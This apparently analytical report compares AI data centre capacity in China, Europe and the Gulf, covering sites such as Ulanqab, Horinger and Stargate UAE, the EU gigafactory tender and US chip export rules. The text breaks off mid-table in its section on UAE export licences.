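China's government launched a policy called Eastern Data, Western Computing in 2021. Most of the country's data centres were near the large eastern cities, while much of its cheap land, wind and sunshine is inland. The policy directs investment to ten clusters, including Zhangjiakou near Beijing, Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Gui'an in the south-west. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, in the newsletter sinocities, puts the planned investment at 400 billion yuan, or about $55 billion. The western sites are meant mainly for work that can tolerate delay, such as training. But Ulanqab can also serve chatbots, because a signal from there reaches Beijing, 350 km away, in about two milliseconds.

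Ulanqab has become the centre of the new construction. Its average temperature is about 4°C, which reduces the load on chillers, and engineers from Beijing can get there in two hours by train. Huxiu attributes the boom mainly to the electricity grid, because the city already had these other advantages in 2013 and for a decade attracted mostly storage and backup. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company under the regional government, which can let wind and solar farms supply data centres directly. This is harder to arrange in areas under the national grid company.

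Demand is at least as good an explanation. Caixin Global reports that Alibaba's cloud division, which now operates nearly half of the city's data centres, ran out of capacity there when demand surged in late 2023.

Chinese press reports of how much a 1-gigawatt data centre project can save on electricity differ tenfold. Huxiu says direct connections save nearly 500 million yuan a year, while Caixin Global says Ulanqab's low prices can save 5 billion. A 1-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price gap of 0.25 yuan per kilowatt-hour between Ulanqab and the east would save about 2.2 billion yuan. Caixin Global's figure would require a gap of 0.57 yuan, more than the full price of electricity in Ulanqab.

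### The largest Chinese sites

The largest operating Chinese site with a published estimate is a campus owned by the data centre company VNET. The campus has about 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, and ByteDance may own and use them. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 388,000 H100e on 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, which would make it the first site in China with more than the 320,000 H100e that a frontier training run requires.

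Huawei's own site at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, had 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Another building should bring it to 104,000 H100e in late December. A further building is due in early 2028 and can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill about 76% of it, the reported rate for racks in the surrounding district.

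Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Alibaba's site north-west of Beijing has 32,000 H100e of computing capacity and 169 megawatts of power. The site has almost as much power as Horinger but a much lower estimated computing capacity, because Epoch AI thinks it uses Nvidia's H20 chips. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 H20s at the site, about a seventh of all those China bought. No public document confirms the chip count, which Epoch AI derived from the cooling equipment and the H20's power draw.

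Developers have announced much larger sites. Envision, a Chinese green technology company, opened a 120,000-square-metre building in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports. Envision calls the building the world's largest single AI computing facility and plans 2 gigawatts for the whole campus, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, even the full 2 gigawatts would support about 950,000 H100e, two thirds of Colossus 2's present capacity.

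DeepSeek plans to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, in both its own and rented buildings, and wants some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) cites Bloomberg for these plans. Bloomberg's sources didn't know which chips DeepSeek would use. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, is building a 1-gigawatt project with only domestic chips.

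The computing capacity that a gigawatt can support depends heavily on the chips. If each Ascend 950DT needs as much power as Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, a gigawatt would run about 560,000 of them, more than the 320,000 that Huawei will probably make in 2026. Those 560,000 chips would provide only about 280,000 H100 equivalents, less than a frontier training run needs today. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should perform better, but Huawei depends on scarce foreign memory to make it.

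### Is Horinger 7% or 5.5% of Colossus 2?

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* stated that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger had 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's directory then listed 1,112,000 for Colossus 2. Later that month, Epoch AI raised the Colossus 2 figure to 1,475,000, which lowered the ratio to 5.5% while Horinger's capacity stayed the same.

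The comparison is still slightly unfair to China. VNET's campus has 8.3% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but nearly 18% of its power.

Inner Mongolia as a whole, China's best-known region for cheap power, had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity in May 2026 and about a seventh of the country's total computing power, according to official figures reported by China Daily. If the petaflops figure refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 300,000 H100e, or about a fifth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

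### Idle data centres

China has both idle data centres and a shortage of AI computing. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that the country has overbuilt AI computing capacity and underuses it, and that generating more electricity will not fix this. ChinaTalk's rough estimate that only 10–30% of Chinese chips are in use at a given moment also suggests underuse.

Official data centre counts include very different kinds of facilities. In 2023 China had 633 large data centres but only about 60 centres for AI computing (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Many sites in western China still do mainly storage and general computing, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*.

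The number of racks in a data centre can be a misleading measure of its computing capacity. China Daily reports that one centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 672 racks with 20,000 petaflops, while the state power company Datang is building one in Ulanqab, in the same region, for 6,400 racks with 6,000 petaflops. Horinger averages about 30 petaflops per rack, equal to about 30 H100s if these are 16-bit figures, and Ulanqab less than one petaflop. An empty rack like those planned for Ulanqab is of little use to DeepSeek, because it lacks the power and cooling that modern AI chips need.

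Some idle AI chips are probably too old, too few in one place or too poorly connected for large models. Local governments also had reasons to build data centres whether or not there were customers. Better software and shared booking systems could allow some of the idle chips to run models for users, but the chips would not form a large training cluster.

### Europe's grid queues

Europe's established data centre markets are Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. MUFG reports that Germany has already allocated its grid connections for more than five years, and that city restrictions around Amsterdam have slowed approvals. In Madrid, developers have planned more than four times as much capacity as the grid can supply. Silicon Continent adds that most of the Netherlands bans data centres that draw more than 70 megawatts.

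These queues are pushing more than half of the growth in AI capacity out of the five old centres, mostly to the Nordic countries and southern Europe. A developer may also look for a closed factory or power plant. Europe 2031 points out that some old industrial sites in Germany and Poland still have grid connections of about a gigawatt, which a data centre could take over.

France has the largest plans for AI data centres in the EU. It generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants, and President Macron promised support for construction and 1 gigawatt of nuclear power for the largest site. In 2025 Silicon Continent, using Epoch AI's list of clusters, put that site at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and listed other French projects of nearly 400,000 each. Europe 2031 forecasts that France would have almost 8 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031 if developers complete most of what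 they have announced.

Portugal's main project is Start Campus in Sines, on the Atlantic coast, with up to 1.2 gigawatts planned. According to paczyzak's *Data center incentive schemes*, the government treats data centres as projects of national interest, which moves them up the queue for grid connections, and its new strategy limits how long permits may take. The largest plans in Germany are for more than 500 megawatts at one site. Europe's public programme will add its own sites.

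The EU's operating capacity is much more scattered. MUFG counts 3,346 data centres of all kinds in Europe and about 10 gigawatts of capacity at commercial operators that rent out space, so the average is a few megawatts per data centre. A developer that needs 270 megawatts of Nvidia chips in one place for a training run would have to wait for one of the planned sites.

Mistral, the leading French AI developer, has committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden because electricity there is cheap and low-carbon, according to interface. If that sum covers both buildings and chips, it would pay for roughly 35 megawatts, or perhaps 40,000 H100 equivalents. That would be enough for useful research but is only an eighth of what a frontier training run requires.

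Some of Europe's best-documented sites are in Norway, outside the EU. The American cloud company CoreWeave operates about 51,000 H100e on 42 megawatts there. A larger site near Narvik, in the far north, should reach 265,000 H100e on 92 megawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. The British company Nscale probably owns the chips, and Microsoft will probably use them. Local hydropower costs 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

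The Narvik estimate looks optimistic. It implies about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, more than twice the ratio at Colossus 2, so Epoch AI presumably expects the site to use Nvidia's new Rubin chips. With Blackwell chips, the same 92 megawatts would power about 110,000 H100e. No building at the site was operating in July.

The United Kingdom is also outside the EU. London is Europe's largest data centre market, with 1.5 gigawatts of capacity spread over more than 150 buildings, most of them far too small for AI training. Developers plan at least one British AI site above 500 megawatts.

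Europe 2031 forecasts 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031, which would mean adding 19 gigawatts in five years. The European Data Centre Association, whose figures MUFG cites, forecasts that commercial operators will add about 13 gigawatts for all purposes over the same period. The association's forecast excludes data centres that large cloud companies build for themselves, but it still suggests that many of the announced AI sites will be late or smaller than planned.

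### Stargate UAE

The governments of the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first phase, two buildings with 200 megawatts, has not opened. On 8 December 2026, G42's data centre company Khazna announced that it had finished constructing the buildings and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power and cooling systems before customers use the buildings.

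The first phase of Stargate UAE is late. It was due to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* assumed that the site would have the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips in operation on 1 December, but its latest satellite image was more than a year old. That figure is still a reasonable estimate of what the buildings can hold. The number of chips they receive will depend on US export licences.

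Epoch AI's date of January 2028 for the full gigawatt also looks too early. Its optimistic case had construction of eight more buildings starting in December 2025 and taking a year and a half. Khazna was only preparing for the next phase in December 2026, so the same building time would put completion in mid-2028 at the earliest. This fits better with G42's own target, given in October 2025, of finishing the full build-out in three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025).

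Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That site is more than a year late. Together, the two projects give the UAE 300 megawatts of nearly finished capacity, more than any single Chinese site has in operation.

### Gas, sun and heat in the Gulf

Zanon writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the full 5 gigawatts could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The country would have to build power plants alongside the data centres. Its plan combines nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

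Solar power is cheap in the desert but hard to match to a data centre, which runs day and night. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. If solar panels deliver the equivalent of six hours at full power each day, the site needs at least 4 gigawatts of them, plus batteries that can store around 16 gigawatt-hours for when the panels produce too little. Nuclear plants run steadily but take many years to build, so gas turbines will probably supply much of the early growth.

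Heat raises the cost of large sites but doesn't prevent them. Nordic data centres can cool with outside air for more than 4,000 hours a year, almost half the time. In Abu Dhabi, chillers use more power through the long summer, when air conditioning also pushes electricity demand to its peak. If heat raised the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.2 to 1.4, a site with 1 gigawatt of IT load would need another 200 megawatts on the hottest days.

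The later parts of the campus will probably be built at several sites around the UAE because of the Iranian attacks, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). That would make it harder to use the whole campus for one training run.

Saudi Arabia's large data centre projects are still plans. Europe 2031 lists a 1.5-gigawatt DataVolt campus in Neom, on the Red Sea, and two 1-gigawatt projects involving Humain, the state-backed AI company. One of the Humain projects is a joint venture with AMD and Cisco. For the other, Humain has a memorandum of understanding with Saudi Telecom that doesn't oblige either company to build.

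### The largest sites compared

The table lists the largest of these sites at each stage. The EU has many smaller operating sites, none of which is close in size to the Chinese ones.

| Stage | Region | Site | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 |
| Operating | Norway (outside the EU) | CoreWeave | 42 | 51,000 |
| Built, not yet open | UAE | Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 | 253,000 |
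| Under construction | China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, 2027 | 700 | 388,000 |
| Under construction | Norway (outside the EU) | Narvik | 92 | 265,000 |
| Announced | China | Envision campus, Ulanqab (first building open) | 2,000 | not public |
| Announced | EU | Start Campus, Portugal | 1,200 | not public |
| Announced | EU | Largest French site | about 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| Announced | UAE | UAE–US AI Campus | 5,000 | not public |
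| Announced | Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom | 1,500 | not public |

Announcements don't always specify IT power, so some of the figures in the last five rows may include power for cooling. American developers are also expanding. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of Stargate UAE.

### Computing per megawatt

A megawatt supports very different amounts of computing depending on the chips. The second column of figures below is the chips' total memory bandwidth divided by the site's power, assuming 8 terabytes a second for each Blackwell, 3.2 for each Ascend 910C and 4 for each H20. The last column gives the IT power needed for 320,000 H100e.

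| Site | Chips | H100e per MW | Bandwidth per MW (TB/s) | MW for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase (planned) | Nvidia Blackwell (assumed) | 1,265 | 4,000 | 250 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,180 | 3,700 | 270 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 560 | 2,200 | 575 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, 910B | 480 | 1,900 | 670 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 190 | 5,000 | 1,700 |

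These ratios are more reliable than the totals. Epoch AI often calculates the number of chips from the power, so an error in the power estimate changes both numbers together. The ratios still depend on Epoch AI having identified the right chips.

Of the sites compared, Zhangbei has the least arithmetic capacity per megawatt but the most memory bandwidth, because its H20 chips have fast memory and draw little power. It could produce about a third more text per megawatt than Colossus 2 when each chip serves only a few users, but Colossus 2 could produce about six times as much as Zhangbei when each chip serves hundreds. Real services fall between these extremes, so the figure of 190 H100e per megawatt understates how well Zhangbei can serve users, though it fairly reflects how poorly the site would train a large model.

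Huawei's next chips will lower the number of H100e per megawatt at Horinger. The building due in 2028 will add about 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, or only about 270 per megawatt. Huawei is trading arithmetic per megawatt for better performance in serving models. The Ascend 950DT has faster memory than the 910C and, by Cunningham's estimate, uses a third as much energy per token generated.

### What China's power advantage is worth

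Some Chinese data centres pay less than half as much for electricity as American ones, according to *China's AI power play*. Horinger, in China, needs about two and a half times as much electricity per H100e as Colossus 2, in the United States, so its electricity bill per H100e would still be about 25% higher at exactly half the price. Provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer subsidies of up to 50% to large sites that use Chinese chips. A 50% subsidy on the half-price electricity would make Horinger's bill lower than Colossus 2's. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American data centres are much more cost-efficient overall, but that unlimited Chinese access to H200s would make the two countries very close in raw performance.

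Abundant power is more valuable to China than cheap power because it makes it possible for Chinese companies to use inefficient chips. Matching the computing capacity of Colossus 2 with the type of chip used at Horinger, the Ascend 910C, would take about 3.1 gigawatts. A developer could not get that much power in Frankfurt or Amsterdam at any price, but it is less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. However, the site would also need about 1.8 million 910Cs, which is more than the 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds that Huawei will make in 2026.

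According to *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, UBS analyst Ken Liu expects China to build another 25 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029, after 5 gigawatts in the past two years. Filling 25 gigawatts would take between 7 and 12 million H100e, depending on whether the chips were Huawei's newer or older models. Using only Chinese memory, the country would make about 1.5 million H100e in 2028. Liu notes that building at that speed depends on China making many more advanced chips. Without them, or a large supply of foreign ones, much of the new space would be empty.

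## Europe's public programme and its reliance on US suppliers

The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money to support as many as seven large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. If bidders build only what the rules require, the sites will have about 600,000 H100e in total, or 41% of Colossus 2's current capacity. They will probably not reach that size before 2029. Nearly all the chips will be American, and American cloud companies may rent much of the capacity.

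### The AI factories

The programme grew out of Europe's public supercomputers, which the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys and runs for the EU and its partner countries. In September 2024, the European Commission's *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals* (2024) invited plans for "AI factories" built around these machines for start-ups, industry and researchers. There are now 19 AI factories and 13 affiliated centres called antennas, and they give small companies free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

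The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100e. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that it ranks among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, but that ranking measures high-precision scientific arithmetic, and most commercial AI clusters aren't entered. JUPITER has less than 2% of Colossus 2's AI capacity. It could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about a month, but only if scientists and all its other users stopped using it during that time.

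### Who may bid for a gigafactory

In April 2025 the Commission announced a plan for five much larger sites. A first request for ideas drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). EuroHPC opened the formal tender on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites.

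Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), companies, investors and public bodies can bid as a consortium or set up a joint company. EU owners must control the coordinator that leads the project, and the organisation that runs the site must have its legal seat in a member state. Other partners may come from any OECD country, so an American cloud company can join a consortium but can't lead it.

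A gigafactory may consist of several sites, in one or more countries, if at least one of them reaches 75,000 H100e. A group that includes Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and the cloud company Nscale plans to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

### Required size and chips

The tender divides the projects into up to four medium and three large ones, and each project has two phases.

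| | Each medium project | Each large project | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 minimum (H100e) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum (H100e) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum power (MW) | 120 | 150 | 930 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase 2 (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

EuroHPC set the final sizes by multiplying JUPITER's size by three or four. The chip requirement is counted in H100 equivalents and is lower for medium projects. Bidders must use the latest chips, and 40,000 Nvidia Blackwells would be enough for a large project. Some news coverage, such as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026), overstates the requirement as at least 100,000 chips for every site.

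The required power could run many more chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, 930 megawatts would run about 1.1 million H100e, or about 840,000 if the 930 megawatts includes power for cooling, as EuroHPC's definition seems to allow.

### Buying computing time

The EU could have paid part of the construction costs. EuroHPC chose to promise to be a customer instead, which works as follows:

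1. The consortium pays for the building, the chips and the running costs.
2. EuroHPC and the host countries sign a contract to buy computing time at an agreed price.
3. The consortium has up to 18 months to open the site. Public payments start once it passes a technical audit and continue for five years.
4. If the EU's next budget provides the money, further contracts pay for phase 2, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand.

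The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the consortia must therefore buy at least about €29 billion of equipment (€5 billion ÷ 0.17). Public buyers would pay €10 billion over time, leaving roughly €20 billion for private investors to recover from other customers.

Investors still have to raise nearly all the money upfront. A guaranteed customer should make borrowing easier. The European Investment Bank also agreed in December 2025 to help finance the sites, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.

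The guaranteed funding is small so far. The EU has committed only €1 billion, and the other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028–2034. In phase 1, a large project is guaranteed €400 million from the EU and member states, or €80 million a year for five years. EuroHPC expects a full gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion.

Initially, half of public buyers' computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones will go to ready-made models and AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. The rest will go to managed systems on which developers can train and run their own models.

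### When the sites will open

All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. A week before that date, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets and commit funds. The deadline for large projects was 3 December 2026.

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027. If it signs the first contracts in mid-2027, the large sites must open by the end of 2028, and the medium ones will probably follow some months later. Money for phase 2 can't arrive before 2028, so the sites are unlikely to reach full size before 2029.

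### What the money buys

The programme's full €30 billion is about $34 billion (Shelton, 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). Epoch AI's site estimates imply a cost of $38 million per megawatt, so this would build and equip about 900 megawatts of capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that capacity would provide just over a million H100e.

| | H100e | Compared with Colossus 2 today |
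|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory, minimum | 100,000 | 7% |
| All seven, phase 1 minimum | 220,000 | 15% |
| All seven, phase 2 minimum | 600,000 | 41% |
| All seven, if investors spend €30 billion | about 1.06 million | 72% |

The last two rows differ because sites of the minimum size cost too little to receive the full EU contribution. At these prices, a large site with 100,000 H100e would cost about €2.8 billion. The 17% limit would keep the EU's contribution below €500 million, so a consortium that wants the full €1 billion has to build about twice the required capacity.

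This calculation assumes that European builders pay American prices and use today's chips. Newer chips will provide more computing for the same money by 2029, but American sites are growing too. In 2028, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should have more than twice the power that all seven gigafactories together are required to have.

The Commission expects the gigafactories and AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). At their minimum sizes, the gigafactories could do that only if the EU now has less than about 600,000 H100e.

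### Could one lab train a frontier model there?

A large gigafactory built to the minimum size would have less than a third of the 320,000 H100e needed for a frontier training run today. If one lab used the whole site, it could repeat Grok 4's 2025 training run about four years after the original.

Public buyers control only part of each site. Their payments equal up to 34% of the equipment's cost, but the price of computing time also covers electricity, staff and profit, so the buyers will probably get less than a third of the capacity. Even a share of 34,000 H100e could perform only about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total but probably four times what Kimi K3's pre-training took. If governments gave one European lab their whole share of a large site, the lab could therefore train a model like those of the leading Chinese labs.

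The contract makes such an arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Operators must make their best efforts to give public buyers an undivided block of chips for very heavy work, such as training a large model. But governments would then have to turn away many smaller users, whom the programme is also supposed to serve.

Spreading the money over seven projects is a serious disadvantage for training. With the same €30 billion, investors could build a single site about the size of Stargate Abilene, the second-largest in the United States, and train a frontier model on a third of it. But each member state commits money to a site on its own territory, as EuroHPC JU explains in its answers to bidders, so governments have little reason to pay for one site in another country.

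A bidder may build more than the minimum, but the EU's contribution to each project is capped. Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, described the likely bids before the tender opened. The largest on Lockwood's list is AION, a plan led by the French cloud company Scaleway for the equivalent of 288,000 H100s on 200 megawatts. That is close to the capacity needed for a frontier training run, but AION would divide it among several clusters. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica was leading a smaller bid, with 54 megawatts at first and up to 179 later.

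### The dispute over demand

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". Supporters argue mainly that European start-ups, universities and public bodies would get access to far more computing than the AI factories can offer, and that they could develop AI on infrastructure under EU law.

The most detailed criticism is Sieker's *Built for Purpose* (2025), published by the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Sieker argues that the EU has concentrated on supplying computing without establishing who will use it. Chips are too expensive to leave idle, so operators usually find either one lab that will use most of a site's capacity or many customers with smaller needs.

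The first option requires a lab with very large demand for computing. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. American labs had trained 28 of them, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, had trained two. Mistral has arranged its own large site in France with the cloud company Fluidstack. Sieker therefore considers it very unlikely that European labs could fill the gigafactories.

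Sieker recommends the second option, but it would change the sites' purpose from training frontier models to mostly adapting and running models for ordinary companies. The sites would then compete with specialised AI cloud companies, which are often cheaper. Some of these competitors are European, which weakens the argument that customers need a gigafactory to avoid American providers. Sieker suggests that gigafactories should offer software, training and support, and that bidders should provide evidence of demand.

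EuroHPC's tender addresses some of this criticism. It is for managed services, and bidders can start with a third to two fifths of the final capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that bidders must also show customer interest, for example through letters of intent or signed contracts.

Supporters can also point to a shortage of data centres. In a June 2026 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that demand in the EU exceeded supply by almost 3 gigawatts and reported that Mistral thought the shortage could hinder its work. But the estimate covers data centres of all kinds, and the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand by 2028. The 76 proposals from 2025 are weaker evidence because they came from organisations that wanted to build sites, not from customers.

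Empty gigafactories now look less likely than in 2025, because American labs are short of computing capacity and could rent whatever Europeans don't use. The greater risk, which Open Future describes, is that the customers large enough to make a site profitable will probably include the American companies the EU wants to depend on less.

The rules allow cloud companies such as Microsoft to rent part of a gigafactory and run their own services there, exempt from most of the sovereignty conditions. The site must still screen all users, and a public oversight body must approve foreign customers who raise security concerns. Before the tender opened, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC for a stricter rule that would reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company had a dominant position. The proposal covered only bidders, so it would not have stopped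 such companies from renting most of a site.

### Who owns Europe's private capacity

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission's impact assessment. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each. European companies' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. These are shares of revenue from all cloud services. No public source gives a similar breakdown for AI chips.

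American companies also have an advantage in obtaining new sites. They often rent space before a building is finished, and developers like these contracts because they bring in money quickly and reliably. European cloud companies compete for what remains, and they have much less to invest. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025, while the French company OVHcloud invested €361 million in its whole financial year, about as much as Google spends in four days.

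Specialised AI cloud companies are Europe's strongest challengers. Sieker's 2025 list includes the Dutch company Nebius's site in Finland, with 60,000 H100e, and two sites of 500,000 H100e each that the French company Sesterce plans by 2030. It also includes Mistral's site with Fluidstack, at 500,000 H100e in 2026 and one gigawatt in 2028. Many of these figures come from announcements, and Europe's operating sites are still far smaller.

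Companies from outside Europe may use computing capacity that European companies own. For example, Microsoft is the likely user of Nscale's chips at Narvik in Norway. If Microsoft has a long contract, it will have more control over that capacity than any European lab.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The EU's data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, so tripling it means adding about 25 gigawatts. The gigafactories' required 930 megawatts would be less than 4% of the increase. Private companies would have to build most of the rest, and American cloud companies are the most likely to have the money. The proposal also includes common EU standards for how independent a cloud service must be from foreign control, which public bodies would use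 when choosing providers for sensitive work.

### American law and American chips

Europe depends on the United States for cloud services and chips, and the two dependencies call for different remedies. American cloud companies must obey American law even when they operate in Europe. European companies that run everything else themselves still need American chips.

The CLOUD Act allows US authorities in criminal cases to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French permission. The Commission also cites a case in which the International Criminal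 Court's chief prosecutor lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

The gigafactory rules deal with this first kind of dependence fairly well. They do much less about chips.

| Part of a gigafactory | What the tender requires | Remaining dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Site and operator | In the EU, with a coordinator under EU control | Little |
| Operating data | Storage in the EU, under EU law | Little for the operator |
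| Large customers' services | Screening of users, but few sovereignty rules | High if the customer is American |
| Software | A European-controlled system within four years of opening | High at first |
| AI chips | The latest available, with European chips optional | Nearly complete |

The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, according to the European Commission. Intel planned two large factories in Magdeburg, Germany, but cancelled them in July 2025. The Commission has since proposed a new Chips Act meant to increase demand for European chips, especially for AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU seeks to boost Europe’s chip demand in tech sovereignty bid*). Higher demand could help European chip designers, but they would still need a foreign factory to make their most advanced chips.

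For now, the Commission is trying to secure access to American chips. As a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States, it has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help gigafactory consortia get hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The letters may help Europeans obtain chips, but they don't bind the US government, which sets export rules.

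US export restrictions could affect even allies. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A future restriction would not disable chips that Europeans already own, but EuroHPC assumes that such equipment normally lasts five years, so a gigafactory that could not buy new ones would soon fall behind.

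### Does ASML give Europe leverage?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which TSMC needs to produce Nvidia's chips. If the United States restricted chip sales to Europe, the Dutch government could withhold export licences for new machines, spare parts or maintenance. The Europe 2031 project suggests that Europe could use this leverage to obtain more American chips.

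The threat to delay deliveries of ASML's chipmaking machines is credible mainly because the machines are scarce. If the shortage that Europe 2031 forecasts occurs, delays would hurt American companies' plans. No other company could replace ASML within a few years.

The threat would be difficult to use, though. Chipmakers' existing machines would keep working for some time, so withholding new ones would reduce chip production only gradually. Halting maintenance would reduce it faster. Either measure would first harm TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers, and Europe would lose part of its own chip supply. The US government could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

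ASML's position is therefore more useful for deterring the United States from cutting off Europe's chip supply than for winning Europe a larger share of chips. The decision to use it would also lie with the Netherlands, which was not among the 18 member states that had signed up to buy computing time from the gigafactories when the tender opened.

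## US licences, ownership and war risk in the Gulf

Since July 2026, American companies have been able to sell any number of AI chips to G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, without an export licence. That permission ends in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company. Sales to Humain, its Saudi counterpart, still require licences. The first chips under the UAE's agreement with Washington arrived in May 2026, during a war in which Iran repeatedly struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

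### How the export rules changed

American companies have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023. A year later, the Commerce Department opened an easier route, which Freifeld describes in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. A data centre could apply to become a "validated end user" and then receive chips under one general authorisation.

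In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing that rule, but the requirement is still in the regulations. The Commerce Department doesn't enforce it for most countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The department does enforce it for countries on several lists of security concern, and for companies whose headquarters or parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The UAE was on the list that covers missile technology.

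On 10 July 2026 the department took the UAE off that list. It kept the licence requirement for chips but exempted three groups of buyers:

| Approved recipients in the UAE | Limits |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | State-owned companies and contractors don't count |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies |
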